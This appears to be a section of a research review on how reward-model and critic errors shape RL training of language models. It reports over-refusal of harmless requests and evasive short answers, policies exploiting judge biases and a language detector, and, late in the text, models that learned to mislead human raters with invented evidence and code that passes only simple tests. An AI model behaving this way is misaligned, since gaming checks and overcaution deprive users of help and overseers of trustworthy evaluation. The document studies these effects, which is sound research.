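Li and colleagues tested RIME, a noise filter designed for random errors, on content-dependent errors in their robot tasks. RIME treats labels that agree with the current reward model as correct and reverses some of those that strongly disagree. The table shows the average final reward over five runs, with errors in 30% of the labels.

| Reversed labels | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
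|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Mostly pairs of similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs with similar predicted rewards | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Pairs chosen for both reasons | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Content-dependent errors did more damage than random ones with two of the robots, but not with Walker. Results varied a lot between runs, so small differences mean little. When only 10% of the labels were wrong, content-dependent errors led to worse results than random ones in 83% of cases. RIME often failed to beat methods with no noise filter. For HalfCheetah, it was the best of the four methods in 6% of the conditions.

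This kind of filter has the same weakness as FA-DPO's reward features, because it uses the reward model to detect errors. If the reward model has learned a critic's bias, labels that reflect the bias will match its predictions and pass the filter, while labels that contradict the bias will look like errors.

Content-dependent errors can also do less harm than random ones. In a pole-balancing task, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model mislabeled 46% of pairs, but the policy still learned to some extent. With random errors at the same rate, it failed completely. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where a wrong label does little harm. For a larger model with 7% errors, the model's errors did more harm than random ones, though that result comes from a single run. A false alarm on a clearly better answer can also do more harm than a mistake on near-identical images,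 since the two answers may differ greatly in value.

### Correcting a verdict that serves as the reward

A result similar to the single-rate proof holds when the critic's verdict is itself the reward. The unbiased correction subtracts the miss rate from the verdict and divides by J. GRPO's normalisation within each group cancels both steps, so the methods apply their corrections after it, as Gupta and Joshi explain. Even then, a correction that uses the same two rates everywhere only rescales the updates, so it cannot make training favour an answer that the verdicts disfavour on average.

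Corrections have nevertheless improved results in some experiments. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Cai and colleagues on rules that raise false alarms by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. A forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. This correction needs only the false-alarm rate, which is estimated during training by having a small verifier check about 10% of the rejected answers.

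A simple weighting shows why the miss rate can drop out. Give accepted answers a weight of a and rejected answers a weight of −(1 − a). A sound answer then has an average weight of

(1 − a)·a − a·(1 − a) = 0.

A flawed answer has an average weight of (1 − s)·a − s·(1 − a) = −J, so the average difference between correct and flawed answers is J, whatever the miss rate. The uncorrected verdict has the same average difference, so if errors depended only on correctness, the gain could not come from a better ordering of right and wrong answers. It could come from a change in the size of the updates, or from the correction tracking the false-alarm rate as the policy's format changes, but the two scores do not show which.

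With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues' method gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) takes a related approach and replaces the standard deviation of the noisy rewards with an estimate of the standard deviation of the correct rewards. Such estimates can fail in small groups. If the miss rate is 10%, J is 0.7 and no answer in the group passes, the corrected pass rate is (0 − 0.1)/0.7, or −14%. *Noise-corrected GRPO* therefore clips negative variance estimates.

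According to Gupta and Joshi, *Noise-corrected GRPO* measured the error rates of real reward models on a labelled calibration set and gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics after correcting for them. One of these models rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. The wrong answers in the calibration set were artificially corrupted, so they may have been easier to catch than natural mistakes. Training also left out GRPO's usual clipping. In a short test with random errors, restoring the clipping raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points, so some of the correction's benefit may depend on leaving clipping out.

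### Wrong answers that the model itself produces

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested forward correction on harder errors. The wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, so the verifier rewarded errors the policy was already likely to make. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction failed even when it used the true error rates.

The averages don't show what happens on the affected questions. Suppose a policy gives the correct answer 30% of the time, its most common wrong answer 50% of the time and other wrong answers 20% of the time. If the reference is that most common wrong answer, the verifier rejects every correct answer and only 29% of the wrong ones, so J is −0.71. If 30% of the questions are like this and the verifier is perfect on the rest, the average J is still 0.49. A correction that divides by 0.49 strengthens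 the updates on every question, including the 30% where they push the policy in the wrong direction.

The policy's range of solutions narrowed too. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the model trained on the noisy data solved more problems than the starting model when allowed one attempt at each, but up to 6.1% fewer when allowed several. Its responses were also 5% to 24% shorter than those of a model trained on clean data.

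*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports more favourable results with similar errors. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the references wrong. Llama models on those subjects, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse once 50% were wrong.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to because they use different baselines. The first compares noisy training with clean training. Gupta and Joshi report that mathematics scores averaged 1.5 points below clean training with 10% of the references wrong, and 9.8 points below with all of them wrong. The second mainly compares a trained model with its own starting point. A Qwen model could improve on that starting point by drawing on abilities it already had, and still score below a model trained with clean references.

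Preparing the model differently before this training also increased its tolerance of wrong references. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* describes a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that was first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. With 70% of the references wrong, this model improved on tests where the standard instruction-tuned version did not. The extra preparation made the model less sensitive to the errors but did not correct them.

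Neither experiment used a critic. A wrong reference answer affects one question, and the answer it rewards may be of no use on others. A critic that wrongly flags unfamiliar library code repeats the mistake on many questions, so a policy can learn a general habit from it. This suggests that a critic's repeated false alarms could do more harm to training than wrong references at the same rate, though nobody has measured the difference. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked for the wrong references.

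## Does the trained model learn to hedge or to be overcautious?

A reward model's bias affects users only through the policy trained on its scores. In theory, that training can turn a slight bias towards cautious answers into consistent caution. Experiments with factuality rewards have produced shorter answers and more refusals, but none isolates the effect of false-positive critiques. However, most evidence on stated uncertainty suggests that models' answers sound too confident.

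### How a small gap becomes a habit

In the used-car example, false alarms made a correct 3-claim answer score 0.354 higher than an equally correct 10-claim answer. When β is 0.1, that gap is enough to multiply the shorter answer's odds by about 35.

The labels favour the shorter answer only slightly, by 58.8 to 41.2, or odds of 1.43 to 1. The reward gap is the logarithm of those odds, so dividing it by β raises the odds to the power 1/β. The policy therefore multiplies the odds of the shorter answer by about 35 when β = 0.1, but by only 1.43 when β = 1. A small β makes the policy strongly favour an answer that only a weak majority of labels prefer.

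The result also depends on how often the reference policy writes each answer. Suppose it writes the 10-claim answer 90% of the time and the 3-claim answer 10%. The last two columns use the gap of 0.602 that remains after correcting for uniform noise.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of 3-claim answers | Odds multiplied by, after correction | Share of 3-claim answers, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
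| 1 | 1.4 | 14% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 18% | 3.3 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 35 | 79% | 410 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 1,200 | 99% | 170,000 | above 99.9% |

With a false-alarm rate of just 1% per claim, the shorter answer is preferred in 53.3% of labels, but at β = 0.1 this would still raise its share of the model's outputs from 10% to 29%.

A larger β limits this growth, but it also limits what the policy learns from correct labels. Raters who value detail can stop the growth. If they choose the fuller answer in 60% of ties, the 3-claim share rises only to 19% at β = 0.1. If they choose it in 70% of ties, the gap favours the fuller answer and its odds grow about eightfold, which is less than they would grow without the false alarms.

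Rare behaviour also grows slowly. If the reference policy gives the short answer once in 1,000 attempts, multiplying its odds by 35 raises its share to only 3%. Training on sampled answers may raise it even less, because fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers would contain a short one to reinforce.

### Four kinds of caution

A policy can avoid a critic's flags in several ways, and each way requires a different pattern of false alarms.

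| Outcome | False alarms that would produce it | When the caution is warranted |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer claims | Every claim carries some risk of a false alarm, and one flag counts against the whole answer | The omitted claims are probably wrong or irrelevant |
| Vaguer claims | The critic wrongly disputes exact figures, names and dates more often than general statements | The model does not know the details |
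| Stated uncertainty | The critic wrongly disputes firm statements but passes the same statements with "may" or "I think" | The model is often wrong when it feels this unsure |
| Refusal | The critic flags sound answers of any kind but passes refusals | The request is harmful, or a wrong answer would cost more than no answer |

For example, a used-car answer can give the mileage at which a particular engine needs a new timing belt, or it can say that belts wear out. Suppose one answer makes ten specific claims, each with a 3% chance of a false alarm, and another makes ten vague claims, each with a 0.5% chance. The critic then flags the specific answer 26% of the time and the vague one 5% of the time. If ties are broken by coin toss, the vague answer wins 61% of comparisons, and at β = 0.1 the policy multiplies the odds of giving the vague answer rather than the specific one by about 77. These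 rates are invented, and no study in this section measures false alarms on specific and vague versions of the same claim.

### Shorter answers from factuality rewards

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward much like the used-car critic. A language model split each long answer into claims and checked them against reference documents. The answer scored 1 if every claim had support and 0 otherwise, with small deductions for poor formatting and thin content. They instructed the checker to be "extremely strict" and to count a sentence as unsupported unless a document clearly backed it, so it will reject some true statements.

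The table shows the average number of correct and wrong claims per answer for Qwen3-4B, calculated from the published claim counts and accuracies.

| Test | Correct claims, before | After | Wrong claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore (biographies) | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| LongFact (general topics) | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| FACTS Grounding (questions about a supplied text) | 7.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

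On the biographies, the trained model made far fewer wrong claims and slightly more correct ones, so its caution was warranted. It also refused about 30% of the biography questions. On LongFact, it made six fewer correct claims per answer and about two fewer wrong ones. Whether that is overcautious depends on how much harm a wrong claim does.

Wang and colleagues describe overly brief answers as an "evasive strategy" for avoiding errors. In a run with a second model, they also observed that the model became cautious first, with its rate of wrong answers to trivia questions dropping steeply in the first 40 steps and its accuracy rising substantially only after that. Rewarding a higher number of claims made answers longer again but gave the lowest accuracy of the remedies they tried.

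These results do not show that false alarms caused the loss of detail, because the policy could raise its reward by making fewer claims even if the checker were perfect. If each claim is 95% likely to be true and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims is entirely correct 36% of the time, and one with 10 claims 60% of the time.

How the reward combines the claims matters as much as the false-alarm rate. The next table gives the average score for each of two fully correct answers when each claim has a 3% chance of a false alarm.

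| Scoring rule | 10 claims | 3 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if all claims pass, otherwise 0 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Share of claims that pass | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Claims that pass, divided by total claims plus one | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Depending on the rule, the same critic thus favours the short answer, neither answer or the long one. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use the last rule as part of their reward. They report that optimising for factuality alone made answers much shorter, which they attribute to real errors rather than false alarms, since it is easier to state one correct fact than 50 without a mistake. They therefore added a term for the number of supported claims and another for beating a reference answer. Averaged over six benchmarks, the share of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points and the number of supported claims rose by 23%.

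The detail term also caused a problem in an early experiment, where a model that knew little about an immigration lawyer answered a question about him with a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, did not reproduce the gain in detail, though they used only a tenth of the original training steps. They also trained one Llama model with five different factuality methods. Before this training, the model made 27.6 claims per biography. Four of the trained versions made between 23.5 and 29.8, so factuality training does not always remove much detail. The fifth made 0.6 because its training examples and reward both favoured short, quiz-style answers, a cause unrelated to false alarms.

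Their check of the automatic fact-checker is more informative about false alarms. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Where the two agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. In a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, these figures imply that it rejects roughly 27% of supported claims, nine times the rate assumed in the used-car example. At 27%, the 3-claim answer would win about 67% of comparisons if ties were decided by coin toss.

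The checker gives a true claim the same label as a false one if its web search finds no support. It probably raises more false alarms on obscure facts, which would push a policy towards well-known ones.

Some rewards have the opposite effect. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding coverage of a list of criteria made answers longer and added unnecessary or false content. Adding a reward for precision shortened the answers while keeping similar coverage. On one medical test, it also raised the win rate against the original model from 10.6% to 68.0%. Shorter answers are therefore not necessarily a sign of excessive caution.

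### Reward models that prefer vague answers

Reward models can favour vague answers even when no critic has influenced the labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of answers to 100 questions, mostly about language technology. A language model rewrote each answer to make it vaguer while trying to preserve its other features, and three people judged each pair. On average, four reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The study's three AI judges also preferred the vague versions more often than people did.

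The researchers suggest that vague statements may be "less falsifiable, and thus less penalized in training data". This resembles the mechanism in the timing-belt example but does not require false alarms, because even a careful rater will find fewer real errors in a vague answer. The study defines vagueness as many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones, so part of the preference may be for breadth, which would work against the pressure towards fewer claims.

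Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 of the reward models' training comparisons. Raters had chosen the answer with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had one, and the answer with more jargon in 54.4% of the pairs that differed in jargon. They do not report a similar preference for vague answers, so the source of that bias is unclear. Training on extra pairs that marked vague answers as worse cut the reward models' disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points. The study did not train a policy, so it doesn't show how much vaguer a model would become.

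### Pressure against stated uncertainty

The evidence on hedging mostly contradicts the prediction of excess caution. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" to answers and scored the results with several reward models. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained the hedge. All the models also scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one, although the hedge would at least warn the user.

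Human raters may have the same preference. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues, without new measurements, that raters often choose a confident but slightly wrong answer over an accurate, hedged one, and that reward models learn this preference from them.

This kind of preference can cancel the effect of false alarms, as with the used-car answers. If the critic flags 26% of direct answers and 5% of hedged ones, the policy still learns to hedge less when raters choose the direct answer in more than about 65% of ties.

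Current models seem to hedge too little. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so hedging separated the two only slightly better than chance. When a question lacked necessary context, the models that answered anyway mentioned the gap or stated an assumption in only 5.7% of cases. In *MMPCBench*, Li and colleagues found a similar tendency with flawed questions about images. Fourteen models pointed out the flaw in only 33.2% of cases on average, and reasoning models sometimes noticed it in their reasoning but left it out of the answer.

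These studies measure the combined effect of all the models' training. They do not rule out that false alarms push models towards hedging, but they suggest that other pressures are stronger.

### When refusing pays

Grading can reward guessing as well as caution. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. With λ = 0, a guess costs nothing, so a model should always answer. With a larger λ, it should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds

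λ / (1 + λ).

The threshold is 50% for λ = 1, the paper's suggested value for homework help, and 99% for λ = 100, its example for medical diagnosis.

False alarms raise this threshold. If the grader catches every wrong answer but also rejects a share a of correct ones, an answer with probability p of being right passes with probability p(1 − a). Answering then pays only if

p > λ / [(1 + λ)(1 − a)].

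With λ = 1 and a = 0.2, the threshold rises from 50% to 62.5%. With λ = 100, the threshold exceeds 100% once the false-alarm rate is above 1/101, or about 1%. The model then earns more reward by refusing every question, including those it's certain to answer correctly. Misses don't prevent this, because even a certain answer is marked wrong too often. Raising the penalty for error lowers the false-alarm rate needed to cause complete refusal.

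Policies do respond to such incentives. For short questions, Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so refusing had the higher expected reward when the chance of being right was below 10%. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the share of questions Qwen3-4B left unanswered rose from about 27% to 85%, while the share it answered correctly fell only from 2.7% to 1.8%. This caution was mostly warranted, because the model had rarely been right when it did answer.

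Rewarding refusals more generously can make training unstable. One of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, alongside other reward terms. Based on these three values alone, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 67%, or above 83% if the grader rejects a fifth of correct answers. Training collapsed into refusals in all runs that used the published learning rate or skipped an initial stage of supervised training. Other runs avoided the collapse, so the incentive alone did not determine the outcome.

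*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports an even larger effect from a reward based on the Brier score, the squared difference between stated confidence and the actual result. Abstention rose from 1–42%, depending on the test, to more than 92% on every test. Rewards that penalised overconfidence did not cause this increase. In both cases, the design of the reward can explain the refusals even without false alarms.

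*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes chat models from 2023 that refused harmless requests, such as explaining how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program. It says such refusals have become less prominent, but Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, still describe over-refusal as a common side effect of safety training. Their safety reward for harmful requests is 1 minus an automatic harmfulness score, so a model can easily maximise the reward by refusing. To keep the model from refusing everything, they also train it on harmless requests, with a separate reward for helpfulness.

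Studies of over-refusal attribute it more to the content of training examples than to wrong labels. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that models learn to refuse harmless phrases that happen to appear in harmful requests. Adding 248 harmless examples built around those phrases balanced safety and helpfulness better than adding about 22,000 general ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces false refusals to standard refusal sentences in the training answers. Models trained only on the reasons for refusing made fewer false refusals, with little loss of safety. Both effects can occur without a critic misjudging a sound answer, so over-refusal is weak evidence that false alarms cause harm.

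### Learning to avoid false alarms

The clearest evidence that a policy can adapt to false alarms comes from an arithmetic experiment. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer. They added known errors to the checker, some random and others dependent on a feature of the answer.

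In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Its false-alarm rate was close to 100% at first, because the models almost always answered in English. The rate fell quickly as the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and the OLMo model learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models still learned to do the sums, but more slowly. A milder error, in which the checker rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark, also delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy.

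If the checker rejects 20% of correct answers at random, the policy cannot lower that rate by changing the language, format or length of its answers. It can lower the rate only when the errors depend on a feature it can change.

A hedged or shortened answer could play the same role as the Chinese one if it avoids false alarms and still counts as correct. Egashira and colleagues measured success by the final number, which is the same in any language. The false alarms did little lasting harm by that measure, but it doesn't capture how an answer in Chinese is worse for a user who asked in English. Similarly, a used-car answer that loses seven useful claims can be fully correct and still be worse.

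The policy must also be able to avoid the error by changing its answers. If a checker rejects every answer on some subject, no change of style earns a reward, and the policy learns nothing about that subject. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with eight artificial biases in AI judges. Policies exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. Policies have also gotten judges to accept empty answers, but there they exploit misses and learn to give useless answers rather than careful ones.

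Naturally occurring false alarms can lower final accuracy too. In another study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a model trained with a rule-based mathematics checker scored 51.82, compared with 54.46 when a second model corrected the checker's wrong rejections. The study nearly compares training with and without false alarms, but its checker was a program that checks final answers, and it measured accuracy rather than caution.

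### Which links are measured

The route from a false alarm to a hedging policy has five links. Researchers have measured some of them separately, in different systems.

| Link | Status | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Critics flag sound answers or claims | Measured | Elasky and colleagues on code; Amatya and colleagues on factual claims |
| A false flag changes a rater's judgment | Partly measured | Jain and colleagues, for single sentences, with false alarms and misses pooled |
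| Detailed, specific or confident answers draw more false alarms | Inferred | Shah and colleagues show that content matters, but did not test these features |
| The reward model learns to prefer cautious answers from these labels | Inferred | Bharadwaj and colleagues found a preference for vagueness, with no critic involved |
| The policy changes to avoid rejection | Measured | Wang and colleagues on factuality; Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic |

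The third link is the weakest. If false alarms do not depend on how detailed or confident an answer is, they will not train the policy to be more cautious. A developer could test this link without training a model by running a critic on short, vague and hedged versions of the same verified answers.

### How critic errors shift during training

A critic's error rates depend on the answers it reviews, so they change as the policy changes. In the used-car example, the critic flags 26.3% of the 10-claim answers and 8.7% of the 3-claim ones. Its average false-alarm rate is 24.5% with the original mix of 90% long answers, and 12.4% after training at β = 0.1, when 79% of the answers are short. The critic's false-alarm rate on each kind of answer has not changed, but a developer who watched only the overall flag rate would see it fall by about half and might conclude that the answers or the critic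 had improved.

Misses can increase at the same time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge answers from a model before and after it was trained on rewards designed to reflect human judgment. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on questions about long texts with one reward model, and by 18.3 percentage points on programming tasks. Approval increased, but the answers were hardly more correct. The trained models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed others.

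A policy can avoid flags by leaving out content likely to be flagged, or by keeping its mistakes and making them harder to find. The second strategy is the opposite of hedging, and it has an advantage when raters prefer detail and confidence, because the answer keeps both.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the policy's own answers at both the start and the end of training. The used-car example shows that those rates are not enough for a critic that may discourage detail. To tell whether the policy has become more accurate or just offers less to criticise, the developer would also need to count the correct claims in each answer, or score the new answers on a fixed mix of lengths and styles.
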